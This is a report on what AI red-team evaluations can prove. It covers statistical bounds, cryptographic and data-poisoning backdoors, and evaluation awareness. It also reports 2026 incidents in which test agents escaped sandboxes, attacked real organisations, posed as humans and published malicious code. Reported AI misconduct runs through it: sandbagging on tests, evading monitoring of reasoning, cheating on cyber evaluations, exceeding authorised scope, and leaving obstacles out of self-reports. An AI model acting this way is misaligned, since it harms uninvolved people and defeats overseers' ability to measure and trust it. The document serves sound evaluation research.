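| What access did they have? | All source code, papers and documentation | Models with cyber safeguards off | Safeguard settings not stated | Full access as developer; outside testers had less |
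| How long did it take? | Four engineer-weeks | December: about 15 hours for an average GPT-6.2 Astra run | Not stated | Stated for some tests, such as 41 hours for the browser |
| What was tried without success? | Lists areas they reviewed only in part | September: Astra completed no attack in about 71% of runs. December: GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run | 140 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges | Includes four organisations' unsuccessful search for a serious jailbreak |
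| What raw evidence is there? | Extracts from the code, with line numbers | December: results, times and costs of runs | Three case studies without technical details | Scores and short extracts from the model's reasoning |
| Who approved publication? | Trail of Bits declared the report public | AISI published both | Irregular published it; any review by OpenAI not stated | OpenAI published its own card |

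The name "GPT-6 Astra" covers several versions of the model, and SecureBio received four of them. Irregular gives only the name, so readers can't tell how close its model was to the one on sale. Even the YOLOv7 report, which names one version as its target, has many links to a different version or to the project's main copy, which changes over time.

An unsuccessful attempt means different things depending on whether the model was the target or the attacker. Four organisations looked for a jailbreak and failed to find one, which is some evidence that the model resists jailbreaks. In the tests by Irregular and in Zero Energy, the model was the attacker, so a failure may show a limit of its abilities. But Irregular does not give the number of attempts per FrontierCyber challenge, and a model that fails a challenge on the first attempt may solve it on the tenth.

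Approval matters most when a developer summarises other people's work. OpenAI's card describes AISI's tests of how easily people can monitor Astra's reasoning. It also reports AISI's caveats that it had little time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and makes no claim about how well monitoring works overall. So a developer can publish unwelcome limits, but the missing sandbox detail shows why readers should look for the tester's own version where there is one. Irregular's page may also be biased, because the company worked with OpenAI on the tests and thanks it for its commitment to them.

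### Why testers withhold details

Trail of Bits published the faulty lines of YOLOv7's code and described how an attacker could exploit them. The code was already public, so a skilled attacker could have found the same faults. The firm released its report more than four months after finishing the review, and the report gave the model's users a list of things to avoid.

Astra found flaws in products that other companies make and other people use. Irregular omits technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in working systems. Publishing those details too early could harm people who had no part in the test. OpenAI gives the same reason for withholding product names, exact configurations and how the exploits work.

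Because of this secrecy, readers have to take the testers' word that a target was hardened, that a flaw was new and that it was as serious as described. Researchers can't repeat the work or compare it with results from another model. A company that runs the affected database can't restrict access to it while waiting for a fix, because it doesn't know which database the report describes.

Testers can reduce these drawbacks without revealing an exploit. They can say how many flaws they found and how many systems they tested, have an independent expert confirm the details in private, and set a date for publishing the rest. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full write-up, which is a short code computed from the text. Altered text would produce a different hash, so when the write-up appears, readers can check that it is the one the testers had when they published the hash.

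There is less reason to keep a software flaw secret once users have installed a fix, but the reasons for keeping other material secret last longer. OpenAI has shown selected outsiders the scenarios it uses to study biological attacks but has not published them, and no software update would make them safe to release. Its internal report on Astra's safeguards also includes details that could help attackers, and the card only summarizes that report. Readers of the card can see OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient, but not all of the evidence for it.

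### Repairs, retests and release decisions

Testers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maintainer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Irregular says it is doing this for every flaw Astra found in Irregular's tests. OpenAI asked Astra to write reports on the flaws from OpenAI's expert tests and propose repairs, then sent the findings to the maintainers.

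These repairs protect the software's users but leave the model as capable as before. Even after the maintainer has fixed the database, Astra can still look for other flaws in that product or another. To reduce that risk, the model's developer has to strengthen its safeguards, restrict who can use it or withhold it. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review risk assessments from 2025 or earlier, disconnect systems that don't need the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

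Published reports often appear before a retest has shown whether the repairs worked. The YOLOv7 report gives recommendations for every finding it describes in full but has no section on a retest, so readers can't learn from it whether anyone fixed the faults. Sometimes the tests themselves need fixing. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of the Zero Energy network and run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This would let it measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to move around afterwards, which it couldn't do before because of the misconfiguration. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's scores on a health benchmark nearly three weeks after publishing them, because it had run the test with the wrong settings. Anyone who quotes a system card should therefore give the date of the version they used.

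A severe finding does not automatically stop a release. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical and released the model the same week. It argued that its safeguards covered the two main dangers, which were criminals using the model and the model taking unauthorised harmful action. Outside testers supplied evidence, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received the internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided.

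OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the strongest example here of a test changing what a developer did, and it concerned the same kind of behaviour that AISI had measured in GPT-6 Astra. But the public learned of it through the press. To judge whether the decision was right, outsiders would need to know how often the model exceeded its scope, how serious those cases were and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. They would also need results from the same tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

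In all these cases, the developer decided whether the evidence was good enough. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement, so the developer doesn't choose whether to have an outside check. The public benefit depends on what access the auditors get and how much of their findings they can publish.

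## How much a test proves when it finds nothing

When a test finds no failures, how much that proves depends mainly on how the testers chose their inputs. If they drew the inputs at random from those the model will receive in use, a short formula gives the highest plausible failure rate. No such formula exists for a search by people trying to break the model, and cryptographers have shown that some hidden faults cannot be found by any practical search.

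### What random testing proves

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of its inputs. The chance that it handles n randomly drawn inputs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

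If the bank's staff check 10,000 randomly drawn payments and the fraud model is right about all of them, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or about 300 mistakes a day if the bank handles a million payments daily. The true number may be far lower, but this test isn't large enough to show that. To lower the upper bound to three mistakes a day, the staff would need to check a million payments and find no mistakes.

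| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A lower confidence level requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers control programs trained by trial and error, reports that a 5 per cent bound requires about 45 clean runs at 90 per cent confidence, compared with 59 in the table.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and the testers count all of them. At a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000, one in 20 runs of 10,000 trials will show no failures by luck, so a tester who discards runs with failures and starts again will eventually get a clean one. The checking must also be reliable. If the bank's staff notice only half of the model's mistakes, the bound doubles to 6/n. The result applies only to the kind of input the testers sampled. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026)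 found no false alarms among 20 components, reported the upper limit of 13.9 per cent, and added that this limit is not guaranteed for kinds of component outside the sample.

A developer who already knows of some failures may want to know how likely a new kind is. A standard estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 3,000 sessions produced six such types, the chance that the next session reveals a new one is about 0.2 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid whenever the testers decide to stop, though this method also relies on random sampling. Its simulations drew 3,000 sessions at a time from 4,961 recorded ones, so the bound could be compared with the true chance.

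### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

An attacker looks for the inputs that make the model fail, however rare they are. If a fraudster can shift each of the 30 features of the bank's blocked payment, which scored 0.2, up or down by 0.067, the payment passes only when all 30 move in the right direction. Testers who chose the directions at random would have one chance in 2³⁰, or about a billion, on each attempt. After 10,000 failed attempts, they could correctly report that fewer than 3 in 10,000 random shifts succeed. But a fraudster who can see the scores needs only 31 queries to work out the right combination.

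Testers therefore search for failures as an attacker would, but a search that fails doesn't provide a bound of 3/n, because each attempt depends on the previous ones. Kaur's way of weighing such a result is to treat the whole search as one trial. Let q₁ be the chance that this search would succeed against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it would succeed against an acceptably safe one. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

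(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were. With q₁ still at 0.9 but q₀ at 0.85, they fall by only a third. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a clean search informative. (These rates are illustrations.)

The same reasoning applies to a fixed list of prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the odds that its rate of harmful answers is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent fall about 14-fold. The same result multiplies the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by 0.77, which is a small change. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

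Testers seldom know q₁ and q₀ for their own search, but they can estimate them by searching models with planted faults, as in the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran. The blue team cleared one of the two models that were hiding their abilities and one of the three harmless ones. Putting these rates into the formula gives 1.5, so a cleared model was slightly more likely to be hiding its abilities than before the test. Five models are too few to measure a rate, but the team's clean verdicts were evidently worth very little, even though it was skilled and had full access to the weights.

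The four organisations that found no serious jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra provided evidence about attackers with similar skill, time and access. Their result is much weaker evidence about an attacker with six months or a new technique. Adaptive attacks, for instance, defeated most of the defences whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

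A language model may receive billions of requests, while a test covers thousands. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how bad the worst of those billions will be, even if the test produced no failure. The method assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution and differ only in number.

A model that refuses a query may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer if someone sends the query again. The method measures this chance, called the elicitation probability, for every test query. Testers who can't see output probabilities have to send each query a hundred times or more and count the harmful answers.

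The testers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores and, for each, note what share of the test queries scored at least as high. Then they fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of those shares, and extend it to queries too rare to have appeared in the test. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, which says that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. The method assumes one of these, the Gumbel shape, for which

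−ln p(n) = c × n^(−k)

where p(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches, and the fitted line supplies c and k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4. The formula multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get the harmful answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, or once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 attempts for the worst of 1,000 test queries.

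Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this forecast, 72 per cent were that close. The average error was about 50-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

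Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which takes less computation than judging whole replies. In a smaller experiment that judged whole replies, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and 75 per cent of its predictions were correct.

The forecasts would fail if attackers studied the model and changed their queries, because the real queries would no longer resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test this. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which queries were in the test. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line a million-fold. The method would also miss a backdoor if no test query contained the trigger, because the ten highest scores would contain no sign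 of it.

### Backdoors that testers cannot detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The firm could sell this service to applicants. The bank wants to test for such a backdoor before using the model.

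The 2022 paper proves that no efficient test exists for some models. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Each proof depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption | What no efficient tester can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original |
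| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard | Tell the backdoored network from an honest one |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The sparse PCA problem is hard | Tell the backdoored network from an honest one |

Digital signatures rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The black-box backdoor is a signature checker that the firm builds into the model. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as the message's signature. If the signature is valid, the checker determines the model's answer. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the key can produce one, so testers could send queries for years without triggering the backdoor. The proof does not rule out someone noticing the checker by reading the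 weights, but even that person could not construct an input that triggers the backdoor.

Hiding a backdoor from white-box testers takes a different method. In the cosine network, each feature is cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input and g is a list of random numbers. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these features. The firm picks a secret key k and draws each g so that it looks random, while making g·k land close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, and because

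cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every feature changes sign, and with it the model's answer. A tester who could tell these lists from truly random ones could also solve lattice problems that underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The firm can use exactly the training data and algorithm that the bank specified, since it tampers only with the random numbers.

These white-box results cover a narrow class of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the networks have a single layer and random weights from a known distribution, unlike the large trained networks in commercial use. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can also get the cosine backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that people without the key can efficiently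 find changes that work even better, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

Researchers have since extended the theory. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be hidden in deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on how far the later layers can stretch or shrink differences. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, and even a tester with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of detecting it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their models with indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor that works on modern image classifiers.

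In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. A better test might have found one, but the proof gives reason to expect otherwise, provided the assumption about lattices holds.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

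The bank might be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n, where the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches n. The program is wrong on a random 15 per cent of its inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three calculations are correct about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 different values of u and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right about 99 per cent of the time. Someone who chose x and y to hit a fault gains nothing, because the program works on random numbers instead.

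The method carries over to models when the true answers follow a simple enough rule. If the real risk of fraud were close to a linear function of the 100 features, the bank could calculate an answer for a suspicious payment from the model's answers to randomly chosen payments. The 2024 paper also covers polynomials and a family of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The assumption concerns the true answers, so a dishonest supplier cannot undermine it by tampering with the model. But no such rule is known for what a language model should reply. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows, for a somewhat different definition of defence, that efficient defence is impossible when the class of models is rich enough to support obfuscation.

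### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

Outsiders can plant backdoors too, because language models learn from web pages that strangers can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported how many poisoned documents this takes. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish.

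| Model size (weights) | Training data (tokens, or word fragments) | Share of the data in 250 documents | Did 100 documents work? | Did 250 documents work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | No | Yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | No | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | No | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | No | Yes |

The successfully poisoned models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The team trained 72 models, including repeats and runs in which the two smaller sizes had half or double the usual data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, 0.1 per cent would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times the number in the 250 documents.

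The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Trying phrases similar to the trigger may not help a tester find it. In experiments with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, similar-looking phrases rarely activated it. Query-based searches rely on small signs of progress, and this backdoor gave almost none.

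A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model they tested was also small by commercial standards, so the experiment doesn't establish that 250 documents would compromise a commercial product.

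A backdoor planted by poisoning the training data can be easier to study than a cryptographic one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned data. The attacker's training procedure must be able to learn the rule that recognises the trigger, so a white-box tester can learn it by running the same procedure. The tester needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used, but some must contain the trigger, and a tester whose results are all clean has none that do. The result also doesn't apply to the 2022 cryptographic backdoors, which enter through the random numbers used in training or through the weights.

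### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the model's answer, like the earlier proof for the bank's linear model. For neural networks, exact proofs rely on formal logic, and *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) says that such proofs cannot scale to the ImageNet photographs used in the earlier experiments.

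Randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most common answer under random noise, does work at that scale. If a share p of all possible noisy copies of an input would get that answer, it stays the same for any change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. R measures a change by its L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. With σ at 0.5 and p at 84 per cent, R is about 0.5.

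The model's owner has to estimate p by sampling, and the formula for clean trials applies again. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 97 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and R is 0.94. If 10,000 copies all agree, R is 1.72, so using a hundred times as many copies less than doubles the protected distance. The bound is valid here even if an attacker chose the input, because the owner draws the noise at random afterwards.

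*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reported an ImageNet classifier that was provably right on 49 per cent of images under any change with an L2 size below about 0.5 (127/255). If such a change is spread evenly over the 150,000 numbers in a photograph, each number moves by about 0.0013 of its range, a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The attacks that Liu and colleagues compared could move every number by 0.05, giving an L2 size of 19, nearly 40 times the certified limit. Those attacks could therefore still fool a classifier that has this certificate.

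| Type of certificate | Models | Changes covered | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | Linear models, such as the bank's | Any stated limit on each feature | Exact |
| Formal verification | Small networks | Usually small changes to each input | Exact |
| Randomised smoothing | Networks up to ImageNet scale | L2 size below about 0.5 in the 2019 example; later versions cover rotation and shifting of the image | High probability, for the smoothed model only |

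A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Smoothing stops a backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise, but Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that a dishonest trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor around larger changes. Their 2024 paper describes a simpler way to defeat smoothing, in which the trainer corrupts the model's answers for every input near a chosen one. If the bank smoothed such a model, it could get a valid certificate that a particular fraudulent payment will always pass.

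## Where test conditions differ from real use

The bound for clean trials assumes that the model treats test inputs like any others, and that the tested model is the one people will use. The first assumption can fail if a language model recognises a test and responds differently, and the second can fail after any update. The test environment also differs from real use, because giving a model access to the real internet during a test may harm people. Testers also usually need permission from the company whose product they are testing.

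### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it suspected a test and would "prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". According to Anthropic's system card, the model often recognized when it was being tested.

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, so testers find fewer failures. In a test of dangerous abilities, it may perform worse than it could and look less dangerous than it is. Both errors make the model seem safer. For a safety test, the size of the error follows from

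measured failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀

where a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, f₁ is its failure rate in those runs and f₀ its failure rate in the others. Suppose that a model recognises 80 per cent of the tests, fails 1 per cent of the time when it does and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Testers would measure a failure rate of 2.8 per cent. Users, whose requests don't look like tests, would see 10 per cent.

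Testers could correct for this if they knew which runs the model had recognised as tests. The simplest way to find out is to read its written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how testers will grade or reward the model. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Suppose the model in the example mentions the test in only half of the runs where it recognises it. If testers discard the runs that mention the test, they keep 60 per cent of the total, and the model still recognised the test in two-thirds of those. They would estimate a failure rate of 4 per cent, which is closer to the true rate but still far too low.

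Testers with white-box access could train a probe on activations from tests and from ordinary use to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They could also run each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the model behaves better in the first version, the difference measures the effect of those signs, whether or not the model mentions them.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seems to be increasing. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that the older model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so. The increase could mean that the new model recognises more tests, or that it more often mentions recognising them. OpenAI also found that the new model was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some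 tests.

The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra conflict, and evaluation awareness may be one reason. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests for the High risk level and slightly better in those for the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. SecureBio found that some scores rose and others fell, and two experts rated the model weak at thinking up threats. thezvi suggests that the model recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. The results are consistent with that, but also with ordinary differences in what the tests measured. Testers could check using the retraining method from the auditing game, although it produces false alarms.

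After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have better judgement, or it may be better at recognising this sort of test. OpenAI advises readers to interpret the absence of failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

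A model that detects a test can also look more capable than it is if it finds a way to cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that takes the answer from the test software has shown some skill, but not the skill the testers meant to measure. Testers need to check how the agent solved the task before they count it as a success.

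One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, which is difficult even for specialists. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took precautions to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a more elaborate disguise for testing an agent that browses the web in Chrome. Google made thousands of synthetic websites, but the agent tended to suspect a test when told to visit an address that plainly belonged to a test server. The engineers therefore let it request the real address of a site such as YouTube, while the sandbox intercepted the request and returned the synthetic page. A model could still notice other clues, such as a site with too few users or a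 task that is too neat.

### What changes after the test

Testers have far less time than attackers, who can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as the company's typical turnaround for a set of evaluations involving thousands of simulations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled person needs an average of 200 hours to find a serious jailbreak, and that each hour of work offers the same chance of success. The chance of finding it within t hours is then

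1 − e^(−t/200)

A team with 40 hours has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding, so it would report a clean result about four times out of five. If 50 equally skilled attackers each spend 100 hours, at least one is almost certain to succeed. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, published by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes an early government test of an Anthropic model in which the testers had limited time and resources.

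Limits on computing power have a similar effect. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. A failure under a low cap may therefore show only that the agent had too little computing power. AISI has released a tool that makes better use of limited computing power by shifting it to the tasks with the most uncertain results.

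Real conversations also run longer than many tests. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 arguing that testers who send isolated prompts and count refusals can miss what a model does in actual use. A user can start with an acceptable request and gradually change the context, and a test that ends after one reply doesn't cover those later turns.

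Even a thorough test covers only one version of a product. A developer may later change the weights, add a tool or adjust a filter, and each change can affect how the other parts work. For example, a filter threshold that suited the old model's answers may let through harmful answers from the new one. A jailbreak that once produced only text becomes more serious when the same model gains access to email. If the bank retrains its fraud filter each month, earlier test results can become outdated, but the weights that the fraudsters worked out from the old model also no longer apply.

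An update can weaken a model's safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, was less resistant to jailbreaks. According to thezvi, OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals, but this only partly fixed the problem. The updated model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, so any test that relied on those reports would have become less reliable.

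Outsiders can also undo a safeguard by fine-tuning the model. In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily last after further training. Testers would miss this unless they retrained the published model.

The abilities a safeguard has to contain can change just as quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. By December, two models had taken over the much better protected Zero Energy network. A bank that had relied on the April result to judge its defences sufficient would have had to reconsider within eight months.

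One remedy is to test again after each significant change. A developer can repeat old attacks automatically, but someone also has to search for new ones, because an update may create a weakness that no earlier attack exploits. Business Standard reports that companies are building internal tests that run throughout development and before launch.

Customers also need to know which tests still apply. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", modelled on the records that software companies keep of changes to live systems. Such records show which version ran, which settings applied, who approved it and what changed. If a tester discovered three months later that its equipment was faulty, customers could use their receipts to check whether the fault had affected their results.

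### Tests that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, developers and testers disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during cyber tests. SC Media warns against treating these cases as the same, because the agents got out of their test environments in different ways.

| Test | How the agents reached real systems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal evaluation | They exploited an unknown flaw in software that was supposed to give them only approved packages | They entered Hugging Face's production systems, where investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions |
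| Irregular's evaluation for several developers | Internet access was on by mistake, and a made-up company name matched a real domain | They exploited weaknesses, extracted credentials and reached a production database |
| AISI's cyber challenge | AISI had given them internet access on purpose | In 10 of 122 runs, they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations |

Irregular designed its scenario to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. It checked that the company's name was fictional but missed a little-known real website, which the agents mistook for part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that the models' instructions described the environment as isolated, and that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. This reverses the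 usual worry about evaluation awareness, because wrongly treating everything as a test made the models more dangerous.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems, according to SC Media. Two of the affected organisations had not detected the intrusion themselves. In one case, a model published a malicious package to a public software registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it.

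The behaviour in the AI Security Institute's incident was much more frequent, occurring in 8 per cent of runs, and it involved deception. The Indian Express reports that one agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get someone to approve malicious code it had written. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The British AI minister said the actions failed. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

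AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. With those changes in place, AISI resumed most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had called for real-time oversight because detecting an incident afterwards is not enough.

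An agent without a route to the internet has to break the isolation before it can attack outsiders, and a monitor may stop an agent that finds a route. But monitoring is difficult because a cyber test is full of activity that would look alarming anywhere else. Irregular says that existing classifiers flag most of the attacks that models are supposed to carry out. Its own incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. If a monitor wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of ordinary runs, staff would have to review about 100 false alarms to find one real breach.

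Tighter containment can also keep testers from learning things they want to know. AISI had allowed internet access because attackers have it, and Irregular argues that a scenario without it can be less realistic. In Irregular's incident, one model strayed to a website with a similar name and found credentials that someone had posted there. A real attacker could do the same, but a sealed test would have contained only the credentials that its designers planted. AISI also could not have seen an agent try to deceive strangers if the test network had been closed to them. When a monitor ends a run early, testers may not learn whether the attack would have worked.

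Simulations can restore some of the realism. Google's synthetic web also lets each run start from the same clean state, which is impossible on the constantly changing public internet. But designers can include only what they think of and can build. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly on the network's nested virtual machines, according to Help Net Security. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both made the network easier to attack than an up-to-date one with every protection on. Most companies' networks also contain old, half-forgotten equipment that attackers often look for, and the range had none.

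A sensible compromise is to start with a sealed copy and allow live access only for questions that can't be settled with the copy, with a fixed list of permitted sites and a person ready to stop the run. This setup would have caught Irregular's error only if someone had also checked that the list worked. The company now plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because a real company may have taken one since the last check.

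### Who chooses the testers

CyberScoop reported that, after the incidents, OpenAI said it would review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. This is reasonable, since a badly isolated test of OpenAI's model could harm people not involved in it, but it also gives OpenAI more influence over how outsiders examine its products.

Developers strongly influence access and publication, and they usually choose the testers too. This can bias the published evidence even if everyone is honest. If a developer commissions five tests and publishes only the three that found nothing, each published result may be accurate, but the overall picture is misleading. A testing company that depends on the developer for its next contract also has a reason to word its findings gently.

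In the 2026 incidents, AISI, a government body, published its report on 4 August, a week after it discovered the problem. Irregular waited until its customers had commented publicly, which it said was out of respect for their processes. Its account is detailed and admits an embarrassing mistake, so the wait is evidence that it deferred to customers on timing rather than suppressed its findings.

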